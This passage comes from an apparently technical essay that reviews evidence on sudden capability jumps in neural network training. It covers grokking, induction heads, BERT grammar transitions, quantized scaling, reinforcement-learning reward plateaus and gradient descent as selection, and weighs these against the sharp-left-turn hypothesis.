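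Kumar and colleagues could control the delay with one number, α, which multiplies the network's output. If α is large, tiny changes in the parameters can fit the training set, so the features hardly change and the delay is long. As α gets smaller, the delay shrinks and then vanishes. This happened both in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied and in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In the digit experiment, they removed the delay without changing the size of the starting weights, which earlier explanations had treated as the cause.

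They also varied how well the starting features suited the task. In their example, a network with worse starting features took longer to generalize but reached a lower final test loss, because it had to learn good features of its own.

Jacot and colleagues found that training loss falls without plateaus in very wide networks with larger starting weights. Kumar and colleagues list great width and large starting weights among the ways to make a network lazy, so a setup that makes training loss fall smoothly can also be one in which generalization comes late. These conditions therefore support the argument that small steps lead to gradual change in performance on the training data, but not in generalization.

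The two explanations may describe different parts of one process. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift toward the rich one. In this account, weight decay triggers the drift or speeds it up. Without weight decay, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unclear. The optimizer in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) removed the delay and found solutions that generalize despite having large weights, which suggests that a network does not have to shrink its weights to generalize.

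The same paper also examines whether grokking is a first-order phase transition, like water freezing, as some theorists had described it. Such a transition would involve a barrier between the memorizing state and the general one. The experiments found no entropy barrier in transformers trained on arithmetic, where entropy measures roughly how many parameter settings produce a given level of performance. A change can therefore look sudden on a graph of test accuracy without being a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

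### Simplification as the cause

In a third account, grokking is the network becoming simpler. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer with more than 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic modulo 97. They examined it at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

At step 1,000, when the network was memorizing, the attention components that mattered for its answers were spread across all the layers. At step 100,000, they were concentrated in the first third and the last third. Skipping the attention components in a middle layer then had almost no effect on accuracy, while skipping those in an early or late layer ruined it. The network's internal representations of the 97 numbers had also formed a ring, which fits the dial algorithm. To measure simplicity, Zhang and colleagues sorted the weights into four levels and estimated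 how short a program could reproduce the resulting pattern. This estimate fell steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. They argue that the drop reflects more than weight decay shrinking the weights, because the estimate depends on the pattern of the weights and not directly on their size.

Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a discontinuous leap and infer that the network does not acquire generalization incrementally. Their evidence is too coarse to establish that. Their checkpoints are a factor of ten apart, so they can't distinguish a leap from steady growth in between, and the fall in complexity is spread over 9,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues followed a much smaller network closely and found steady growth. Zhang and colleagues themselves say they use "phase transition" only to describe an abrupt change in what they measured.

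It is also unclear whether simplification causes generalization or only accompanies it. To argue that it is a cause, Zhang and colleagues built a simplified learning machine that groks on the same kind of task. But they gave it an explicit penalty for complexity, so its sharp switch is partly a result of its design, and they say it proves nothing about SGD. The simplification account overlaps with circuit efficiency, since an efficient circuit is simple in one sense, but Varma and colleagues have put circuit efficiency through harder tests.

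Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in other kinds of model, including linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features. Because linear regression doesn't learn features, a move from lazy to rich training can't explain grokking there. They suggest that grokking may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. Their result suggests that explanations based on simplicity or efficiency are more general, although the change of features may still control the timing of grokking in neural networks.

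### How much depends on the setup

Researchers can produce or prevent grokking almost at will. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on image, language and molecule tasks, where it is not normally prominent, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks where it was discovered. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization, which developers can avoid by starting the network in the rich regime.

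The amount of training data matters as much. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking on addition modulo 113 when they trained on 30 to 50 percent of the pairs. With 60 percent or more, the network generalized at once, and with 10 or 20 percent it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. When they trained on 30 percent of the pairs for addition modulo 401, they saw no grokking at any of the six weight decay strengths they tried, because the larger table supplied enough examples to generalize from the start.

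Grokking is still relevant to models trained on abundant data, because limited data causes the delay between memorizing and generalizing, not the sudden learning. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network to add five-digit numbers, with fresh examples at every step, so that it almost never saw a pair twice. Training and test loss fell together, without grokking, but they fell in a series of separate drops as the network learned to produce different digits of the answer at different times. On the repeated-sequence task, an unlimited supply of new data also removed the delay, but the loss still dropped sharply when the induction circuit formed.

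A model that seldom sees the same example twice may therefore learn some things abruptly without ever grokking in the strict sense. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the move from memorization to generalization in large language models, where many skills overlap.

That overlap is one reason to expect less dramatic changes outside these experiments. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation needs two distinct groups of circuits, one fast and inefficient and the other slow and efficient, with nothing in between. With a range of intermediate circuits, the network could move through them one at a time, and test performance might improve in small stages. The researchers expect a realistic task such as predicting text to involve many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with widely varying speeds and efficiencies. The network of Zhang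 and colleagues shows that grokking is not limited to small models, but its task was still a table of arithmetic.

### Consequences for the steering argument

The second premise of the argument was that new behaviour grows out of what the network already does. Grokking supports this if "what the network does" includes its internal computations, because gradient descent built the trigonometric circuit over thousands of small updates. But the circuit did not grow out of the network's visible behaviour. For 8,000 epochs, the network gave the same correct answers to the training questions and did no better on the test questions, while the computation behind those answers changed almost completely. Someone who watched only the outputs would have had no reason to expect an improvement.

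Test behaviour in these networks is a counterexample to the third premise, that behaviour changes gradually over a run. It is a better counterexample than the deep linear networks because it comes from a transformer whose mechanism researchers understand in detail. A defender of local steering can fairly answer that the mechanism did change gradually, as local steering predicts. But the argument equates gradual change inside a network with gradual change in what the network can do, and the first does not guarantee the second.

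Grokking is much better evidence that generalization can lag far behind training performance than that it can arrive instantly. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the cleanup phase took thousands of updates, long enough to save many checkpoints. Its length also depended on choices such as the amount of data and the strength of the weight decay, which the experimenters often made to get a clear effect.

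Grokking is also weak evidence about generalizing far, which is the first claim of the sharp left turn hypothesis. The test questions come from the same table as the training questions. The training set contains 30 percent of the pairs, so the network has almost certainly been trained on each of the 113 numbers many times and only has to combine them in new pairs. It learns a rule for that table. The frequencies it uses are multiples of 1/113, so the finished circuit would give wrong answers for addition modulo 114.

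There is some direct evidence that circuits learned through grokking do not transfer widely. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that had grokked tasks in which they had to combine pieces of knowledge. Even a mature circuit transferred only to a limited extent when the network had to take in new knowledge, and the researchers conclude that these networks had not fully mastered the logic of combining facts. They studied only particular circuits and networks, so the result doesn't show that wide transfer is impossible. For grokking to resemble the jump that Soares describes, a single new circuit would have to improve performance in many domains at once. The modular addition experiments could not have revealed such a circuit, because each network learned only one table.

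## Sudden gains in language models, in pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model trains on text about almost every subject, so a new circuit could improve its predictions in many domains at once. Researchers have found one circuit that does this, and it forms during a short stretch of training. The other jumps they have found in language models are narrower, and some don't show up in the overall loss curve.

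### Induction heads

A transformer uses earlier text through its attention heads, which each pick out some earlier tokens and carry information forward from them. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns. If a passage has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the current word is "Mrs", the head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. It relies on the previous-token component that Howe tracked, a head in an earlier layer that records at each token which token came before it.

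Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 until a model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had grown to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in both small and large models. With a difference of 0.4, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

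Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss has a visible bump there. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic would barely change it. A visible bump therefore implies that predictions changed across a large part of the text. One-layer models, which cannot use one head's output as another's input, had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

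To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the researchers altered the architecture so that every head could mix information about the previous token into its search, which lets a single layer do what an induction head does. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time from small models. Removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, and in small models built only from attention layers, nearly all of it came from these heads.

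The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues studied models with up to 13 billion parameters but did not run the removal test on the full-scale ones, so the evidence for those is mainly that the timing matches. All but a few small models were also trained on the same text in the same order, which could be another reason the timing matches.

A smaller experiment supports the link between the circuit and the jump. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers had to choose a label using examples in their context. For a while they picked at random between the two labels in the context. Then, as the induction circuit formed, the loss fell suddenly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowered the final accuracy by only 0.01 points, so those heads were not solving the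 task by themselves.

In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that passed the test for literal copying and also did more abstract work. One matched words across English, French and German versions of the same text. Another sorted made-up phrases such as "January bird" and "grey bird" by type, and put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier phrases of the right type. These few chosen examples make it plausible that induction heads support general in-context learning, but they don't measure how much of that learning the heads support.

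The change also made some predictions worse. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a model that had just formed induction heads was worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter".

This is the clearest documented phase transition in ordinary language models, because the mechanism and the behaviour change together. In a large model, it happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the way through training. But the change lasts about as long as the training that preceded it, so a developer who watched from the beginning would have seen in-context learning improve for half of the training so far. That is much less dramatic than the jumps after long plateaus in the deep linear networks.

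### Grammar in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained three copies with different random seeds and found that the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. They analysed the first 300,000 of a planned million steps, so the fall took up about 3 percent of that span.

The fall had two stages. First, some attention heads began to specialize in grammatical relations. For example, to predict "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head might attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly". Chen and colleagues measured how often the heads' attention picked out the word to which each word is grammatically attached. This score rose sharply and then levelled off. Then, in the second stage, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test in which it must prefer a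 grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one that differs only slightly.

The scoring rule does not explain these jumps. Chen and colleagues found the same transitions with continuous measures, and again when they plotted the results against the size of the network's weights instead of training steps.

To test whether the specialized heads were needed, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words. With this penalty throughout training, neither stage clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps, accuracy on BLiMP was 67 percent, compared with 74 percent for normal training. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the suppressed model still learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. The specialized heads therefore matter for grammar in BERT, but the average score doesn't support the claim that grammatical ability is impossible without them.

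Models that the penalty kept from using grammatical attention had an earlier drop in the loss, around step 6,000, as they learned a competing way to use context. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty at step 3,000, before this drop, the grammatical heads later formed as usual, and the model was slightly better at step 100,000 than one trained normally. When they lifted it well after the drop, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came. Lifting it during the drop gave the worst results.

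A small change in training over a few thousand early steps determined whether a later jump happened. This fits the view of training as steering, but it also means that a jump can disappear or return depending on the model's current state.

### How many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Neither study explains why a large model's loss usually falls smoothly. If a model gains abilities suddenly, its loss should seemingly fall in steps.

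Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that it is a staircase with steps too small to see. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate units, which they call quanta. Each quantum is a fact or skill that the network either has or lacks. Training acquires the most frequently useful ones first, and the share of predictions that need the k-th quantum follows a power law:

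pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant. Suppose also that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the predictions it still gets wrong are those that need a later one. Adding up their shares gives

L(n) ≈ L∞ + C · n^−α

where L∞ is the loss of a network that has every quantum and C is a constant. This is the smooth power law that developers observe when they train larger models or train for longer.

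With α = 0.4, the first quantum matters for about 32 percent of predictions and the hundredth for about 0.05 percent. Learning the hundredth therefore lowers the loss by only about a two-thousandth of the total possible fall. A developer watching the loss would miss it, even though the model had gone from failing to succeeding on every prediction that needed that skill.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that this can happen. It had 500 subtasks, each of which required the network to compute whether the number of ones among three particular digits in a string of 100 digits was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. Within a single training run, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

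The pattern is less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on about 10 million individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret these gradual cases as tokens whose prediction draws on several quanta, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. That may be right, but we would also see gradual improvement if there were no quanta. The study also compared finished models, so it doesn't show how each one learned during its run.

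If the model is correct, its implications for the sharp left turn are mixed. New abilities keep arriving throughout training, and in a run that sees each example once, the hundredth quantum takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first when α = 0.4. But each later quantum matters for a smaller share of the training text, which suggests that jumps become narrower as training goes on. However, a skill's frequency in text is a poor guide to its importance. A skill needed for one prediction in a million might still determine whether a system can finish a long project.

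### Looking for jumps beneath a smooth loss

Michaud and colleagues knew in advance which subtasks to separate, but nobody has such a list for ordinary text. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that looks for jumps without a list of subtasks.

It divides the loss in two ways. First, it follows the loss on each example separately. Second, it asks how much of each change came from movement in a particular direction in the space of parameters. When a step changes the parameters by Δθ, the loss on an example x changes by approximately

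Σ (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ)

where the sum runs over a set of perpendicular directions b, and the method adds a correction for curvature. Each term is the part of the change that belongs to one direction. POLCA uses directions in which the loss curves most steeply at various points in the run. It then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

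Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Adding a column of digits sometimes requires carrying a 1 from the column before. When they grouped the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves, digits that required a carry made up at most about half of any group, but they made up 97 percent of one POLCA group. About 36 percent of POLCA's groups had their sharpest bend after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already flattened, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

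They then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After discarding directions along which the loss had risen, they had 26 left. For 22 of these, at least one group of examples had a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence.

These results support the idea that smooth training contains many separate learning events, but only in a weak sense of "breakthrough". Kangaslahti and colleagues use a formula that finds where a curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a point. More importantly, the sudden changes appear in the part of the loss assigned to one direction. The actual loss on the same examples stayed fairly smooth, because movements in other directions also affected it. The model's predictions may therefore have improved gradually even when one contribution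 to them changed suddenly. This may be the reverse of grokking on modular addition, where a steady change inside the network produced a sudden change in behaviour.

Both models were tiny by current standards. The method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect both requirements to make it hard to use on larger models.

### Three phases in larger pretraining runs

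Li, Agrawal and colleagues examined public checkpoints of much larger models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025). They mainly studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which were trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

They looked at the list of numbers that a model computes at the last token of a passage, just before it predicts the next one. Across thousands of passages, these lists vary in many directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variation in direction i, the effective number of directions in use is

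exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Variation spread evenly over 100 directions gives 100, and variation in a single direction gives 1.

The loss fell steadily in these runs, but the effective number of directions changed in three phases. It collapsed in a short first phase while the learning rate was rising. It then grew by a factor of two to three as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. In the third phase, the variation became concentrated in fewer directions again. This sequence appeared in every model family and size tested, and in layers throughout the network. Later in training, the larger OLMo-2 model seemed to begin another round of expansion and compression.

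These phases describe a real reorganization that the loss doesn't reveal, but the second and third are long, so they are more stages of training than abrupt events. Whether abilities changed suddenly at the boundaries between phases depends on the test. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved steadily through both long phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts, stayed low and then rose sharply, mostly in the third phase.

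Li and colleagues describe the TriviaQA result as grokking. The comparison has some basis, since the match with short phrases had stopped increasing by the time accuracy rose. But unlike the models in the modular addition experiments, this model had not already solved its training examples while failing on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA needs information from further back in the text than SciQ does. The all-or-nothing scoring of written answers could also contribute. Separating these explanations would require plotting the probability that each checkpoint gives to the right TriviaQA answer.

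A simplified model with two layers of weights went through the same three phases, as long as some tokens were much more common than others and the network had fewer internal dimensions than there were tokens. Ordinary language models meet both conditions, so the phases probably come from the basic mechanics of training on text. It is not known whether the phases cause abilities to appear, and Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

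### Why rewards produce a wait and then a rise

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer only if the model sometimes produces it, whereas every pretraining example contains the right next word.

Suppose a model has two options, and only one of them earns a reward. A single parameter θ sets the probability p of choosing the rewarded option:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

If the reward is 1, the expected reward is simply p. Training moves θ in the direction that raises the expected reward, at a speed equal to the slope:

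dθ/dt = dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

As θ moves, p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of θ. Multiplying the two rates gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, the rate is close to p². A model that succeeds a tenth as often therefore improves a hundredth as fast. Solving the equation gives these times, in arbitrary units:

| Starting success rate | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the total |
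|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 27 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 27 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 27 | 0.3% |

When success is rarer at the start, the wait is proportionally longer, but the rise takes the same time. If a teacher supplied the right answer every time, as in pretraining, the equation would be dp/dt = p(1 − p)². A model starting with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach 10 percent after about 5 units of time and 90 percent after another 13. The long wait in reinforcement learning comes from the extra factor of p in its equation, which is there because the model is rewarded only when it succeeds.

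The figures change with practical methods such as GRPO, which is commonly used to train language models to reason. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the rewards. In its usual form, it also divides the update by the spread of those rewards, which strengthens the effect of rare successes. With many attempts per problem, the wait from 1 in 1,000 would shrink to about 58 units and the rise to about 11. The rise would still be short compared with the wait, but less so than before.

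The equation also treats success as a smooth average. A real run makes a limited number of attempts, and if all of them fail, GRPO has no difference between rewards to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this on a task that requires finding a path through a graph. When the base model never produced a correct answer, none of the methods they tried for giving partial credit, encouraging varied attempts or identifying which steps deserve the reward helped. After they added easier graphs to the training set, the model eventually solved the hard ones with the same learning method.

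### From almost never to almost always

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a jump of this kind in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the factory as a short program in a language the researchers invented for the study, so it could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In the family of puzzles they studied most, the factory had to accept a robot only if its tape contained a particular sequence of colours.

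Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts on the test puzzles. Rewarding only programs that passed every test case led to no improvement. Rewarding programs for the share of test cases they passed led to some improvement, but it stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

Sun and colleagues next began with partial credit, then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 percent of programs were fully correct. Then the rate rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the puzzles, including the 100 it had not trained on.

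The size of each step explains the wait. At each step, the model made 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. At one success in 10,000 attempts, it would average about 13 steps between successes. As successes become more frequent, the model improves faster, which makes successes more frequent still, as the equation describes.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the model had been failing on its training puzzles too, so it had not memorized them. The jump is more like one that follows a wait for reward than one caused by the late replacement of a memorizing circuit.

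Success on these programs is all or nothing, so the scoring may have contributed to the jump. In reinforcement learning, the score is also the reward, so a sharp threshold in the score changes what the model learns as well as how its progress looks on a graph.

Sun and colleagues saw the same jump in a 14-billion-parameter model from another family and on a second family of puzzles. On those puzzles, performance eventually collapsed when training continued after the rise. They used the same random seed throughout. Since the timing of jumps in pretraining differs between seeds, the figure of 450 steps could easily be different in another run.

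They also tried to make the rise begin sooner. Putting the model's earlier successes back into later training did this, but the rise was then slower. Telling the model which test cases its program had failed also made the rise begin sooner, but training became less stable.

The model's success depended heavily on what it had already learned. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues trained it first on simple puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target family. The model mastered the target family if the intermediate puzzles were about recognizing patterns in the tape, but remained poor at it if they treated the tape as a binary number. On a harder family, the model never fully solved a puzzle, even when it received partial credit during training.

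Sun and colleagues and Prakash and Buvanesh got different results with partial credit, which was enough in one set of experiments and useless in the other. They used different tasks, and partial credit can only help if the steps it rewards lead toward a complete solution. Both studies agree on the main point, that new behaviour needed a path of achievable successes starting from what the model could already do. This requirement is the second premise of the argument from local steering, and in these experiments it was also the reason for the long wait before the sudden rise.

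### New abilities or more frequent old ones

A sharp rise in reward might mean that the model has discovered something new, or that it has become much more likely to do something it could already do.

DeepSeek drew wide attention to this question in 2025 with R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning without first being shown worked examples. DeepSeek described an "aha moment" when a partly trained version stopped in the middle of a solution to re-examine its approach. Critics replied that the base model wrote such passages before reinforcement learning. Researchers can't tell from one passage when this behavior began. They have to measure how often successive checkpoints correct themselves and whether the corrections improve their answers.

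Another test gives a model k attempts at each problem and measures pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once. Yue and colleagues, whose work Sun and colleagues discuss, found that models trained by reinforcement learning score higher than their base models when k is small, but that the base models match or overtake them when k is large. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Li and colleagues likewise found that after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than its starting point at 16 attempts but lower at 256.

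An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves each problem in 2 percent of its attempts. On average, it will solve 28 percent of the problems within 16 attempts and 99 percent within 256. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The trained model solves half of the problems, whether it gets 16 attempts or 256. It is far more reliable on one problem but can no longer solve the other.

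Sun and colleagues designed the Manufactoria experiment partly as a counterexample. Their base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, while the trained model solved nearly all of them. They also cite an earlier study in which prolonged reinforcement learning improved performance on puzzles that the base model did poorly on. They make a persuasive case that training produced usable ability, but it is harder to show that the base model had no chance at all. A model with a 0.02 percent success rate per attempt would still have about an 8 percent chance of failing all 12,800 attempts.

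The difference between "never" and "one time in 10,000" matters less for the question of sudden gains than for the debate about reasoning. An ability that works one time in 10,000 is almost useless to a user, while one that works nine times in ten is very useful. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate from the lower figure to the higher one in a short part of a run. But if the rate starts at one in 100, a developer who samples a few hundred answers to each problem will probably see the ability before the rise.

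### How much improved at once

The sharp left turn requires capabilities to generalize far, so the breadth of these jumps matters as much as their speed. They differ widely:

| Sudden change | What improved | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form | Prediction of text that repeats or continues a pattern, on any subject | Many domains |
| BERT's heads specialize in grammar | Many kinds of English grammar | A family of skills |
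| Accuracy rises on TriviaQA | Answers to factual questions, while science questions improved steadily | One kind of task |
| Accuracy rises on Manufactoria | One family of puzzles | One skill |

Sun and colleagues measured breadth most directly in a second experiment. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls in six kinds of scene, such as rotating containers or several balls at once. This time the base model sometimes succeeded, so they rewarded only fully correct programs from the start. The success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 of a 300-step run, then jumped to about 70 percent.

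The new ability carried over to some scenes the model had not trained on. When a scene combined two of the six kinds, the model succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time, up from almost nothing before training. It succeeded 50 to 75 percent of the time on slightly harder scenes, 15 to 50 percent on harder ones, and less than 10 percent on the hardest. It almost always failed on scenes that needed a different kind of reasoning, in which special starting conditions made the ball repeat the same path forever.

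So a jump in reinforcement learning can bring a family of related skills with it. Sun and colleagues suggest that the skills combined well because a programmer can join two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new idea, which would make programming a favourable case. All the transfer tests involved bouncing balls, so they could not have detected a gain in an unrelated field.

Induction heads are the only example here of a sudden improvement that reaches across subjects. They closely resemble the mechanism that Krakovna and colleagues proposed for a sudden general leap, in which one missing skill limits the use of many others. However, induction heads form when a model has seen only 1 or 2 percent of its training text and can do very little. They make context more useful, but the model learns most of its uses for context during the rest of the run. For a sharp left turn, an equally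 general component would have to form late, when the model already has many other skills.

Mixed training may make such a jump harder to see. Developers of large models usually train on many kinds of problem together and report average scores. Sun and colleagues warn that this gives the model less practice on any one hard problem, which can delay a jump, and that the average then hides the jump when it comes. They recommend separately tracking the problems that a model cannot yet solve.

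## Whether gradient descent selects among circuits inside one model

Several of the jumps described so far look like one part of a network replacing another. In the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, for example, a general circuit replaces a memorizing one. This complicates the steering argument, which contrasts training with selection among many candidate models. Training adjusts a single model, but that model may contain competing circuits, and gradient descent may strengthen some and weaken others.

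People disagree about what selection requires. *Optimisation* separates processes guided by predictions from processes shaped by selection. The essay lists gradient descent on Atari games as selection. When a commenter made the common objection that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, one reader replied that it selects among the small steps it could take next. Another suggested that it might select among circuits that already exist in the randomly initialized network.

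Only the last suggestion concerns competing circuits inside a model, and testing it requires a definition of selection. A reasonable definition is that several candidate circuits are present at once, each grows in proportion to its success, and the outcome depends more on how well the circuits perform than on how strong they were at the start.

### How one circuit takes over from another

Let A and B be the strengths of two circuits, and suppose that each grows at a rate proportional to its current strength:

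dA/dt = f_A · A

dB/dt = f_B · B

The growth rates f_A and f_B measure how successful the circuits are. Let x be A's share of the total, A/(A + B). By the quotient rule,

dx/dt = (f_A − f_B) · AB/(A + B)²

The fraction on the right equals x(1 − x). Writing r for the difference between the two growth rates gives

dx/dt = r · x(1 − x)

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how a fitter type spreads through a population. Dividing the output u by its target s turns the equation for the two-layer linear network, du/dt = 2u(s − u), into the replicator equation with r = 2s.

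If A starts with a millionth of the total and r is 0.002 per step, A's share therefore has the same long plateau and fast rise as that network's output, and no single step changes it much. Selection can be as smooth and local as steering and still end in a fast takeover, so calling training "steering, not selection" does not rule out such a takeover.

The match also means that an S-shaped training curve can't distinguish one circuit displacing another from a single ability growing toward a ceiling. The linear network has no rival circuit, and the 1 − x in its equation is only the remaining error. Evidence of selection therefore has to come from inside the network.

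In the linear network, growth is proportional to strength because the strength is a product of two weights, each of which scales the other's gradient. Gradient descent does not always produce such growth. Rare behaviour grows more slowly under the reward equation in the previous section, dp/dt = p²(1 − p)². An option that starts at one in 1,000 takes 1,000 units of time to reach 10 percent under that equation, but fewer than 5 under the replicator equation with r = 1. By this measure, simple reward training favours already common behaviour more than natural selection would.

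The starting point can also determine which circuit dominates when the circuits share a task. Suppose A and B both add to one output with a target of 1, each circuit's strength is a product of two weights, and A reads a signal twice as strong as B's. A's growth rate is always twice B's, but both rates shrink as the error shrinks. If both start at 0.000001, A ends with 99.9 percent of the output. If B starts at 0.001 instead, A ends with only 38 percent, because the error reaches zero and both circuits stop growing before A can overtake B.

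A circuit's success can outweigh its starting point only if training keeps favoring some circuits over others after the network has solved its training examples. Weight decay can cause this because it continues to penalize the circuit that needs larger parameters.

### When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

There is also a formal link between the two processes. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a training method that never computes a gradient. The method adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to each parameter and then checks the loss. It keeps the change if the loss has not risen, and otherwise keeps it with probability e^(−βΔL), where ΔL is the rise in loss and β sets how strict the test is.

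When the mutations are very small, the average change in the parameters per proposal is

−(βσ²/2) · ∇L(θ)

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Individual runs follow the same path plus random noise. If the method accepts only changes that don't raise the loss, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on the slope's steepness. Whitelam and colleagues observed this correspondence with gradient descent in simulations of shallow and deep networks with mutations of realistic size.

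Their method needs only one network, and the equivalence does not extend to methods in which a population of networks exchanges information or the structure of the network mutates. The equivalence also covers only the direction in which the network moves, not how efficiently it gets there. With a billion parameters, a mutation moves the network about 31,600σ in total, but under the strict rule, average progress along the gradient is about 0.4σ per proposal.

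A simple model of natural selection gives the same result. In it, a parent has two offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to survive and become the next parent. Each possible mutation is as likely as its opposite. The one that increases fitness survives slightly more often, while movements across the slope cancel out on average. The expected step therefore follows the fitness gradient.

The argument needs several assumptions, none of which is wholly true of real organisms:

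- Fitness depends only on the genome, and the environment and the rest of the population do not change it.
- The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction and vanishingly small.
- The population is tiny, and organisms don't exchange genes.

The last assumption can be relaxed. A larger population behaves similarly if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next appears, or if organisms mix their genes thoroughly enough that each mutation spreads or vanishes according to its own effects. Separate species can't form in either case.

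Critics of this comparison accept that both processes reduce the loss on average but deny that they are equivalent, partly because their noise differs. If two parameters have no effect on the average loss, but every training example that pushes one up also pushes up the other, SGD will always move them together, while random mutations will move them independently. Step sizes also differ, since plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate and the selection model need not. The proof also assumes vanishingly small steps, whereas much of SGD's practical value comes from working with large ones.

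Defenders reply that standard training methods also differ from one another in noise and step size, and that these details hardly affect broad conclusions. The critics answer that researchers keep inventing new methods because such details change how fast a network learns and which solution it reaches. They also suspect that the result is close to trivial, because a method that tries small changes equally in every direction can get a direction only from the gradient, so almost any such method would count as "equivalent".

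The objection about populations matters most here. Near a saddle point, where the loss falls away in several directions, a spread-out population would split into groups that go separate ways, so it would resemble many training runs rather than one. The equivalence holds only when the model rules out such a split, so it does not show that a single run compares several complete solutions. It does show that a process can accept and reject candidates at every step and still move as locally as gradient descent. That makes the label unimportant for the speed of a takeover, but the differences between the processes could still matter a great deal for which solution wins.

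### Rival circuits in small networks

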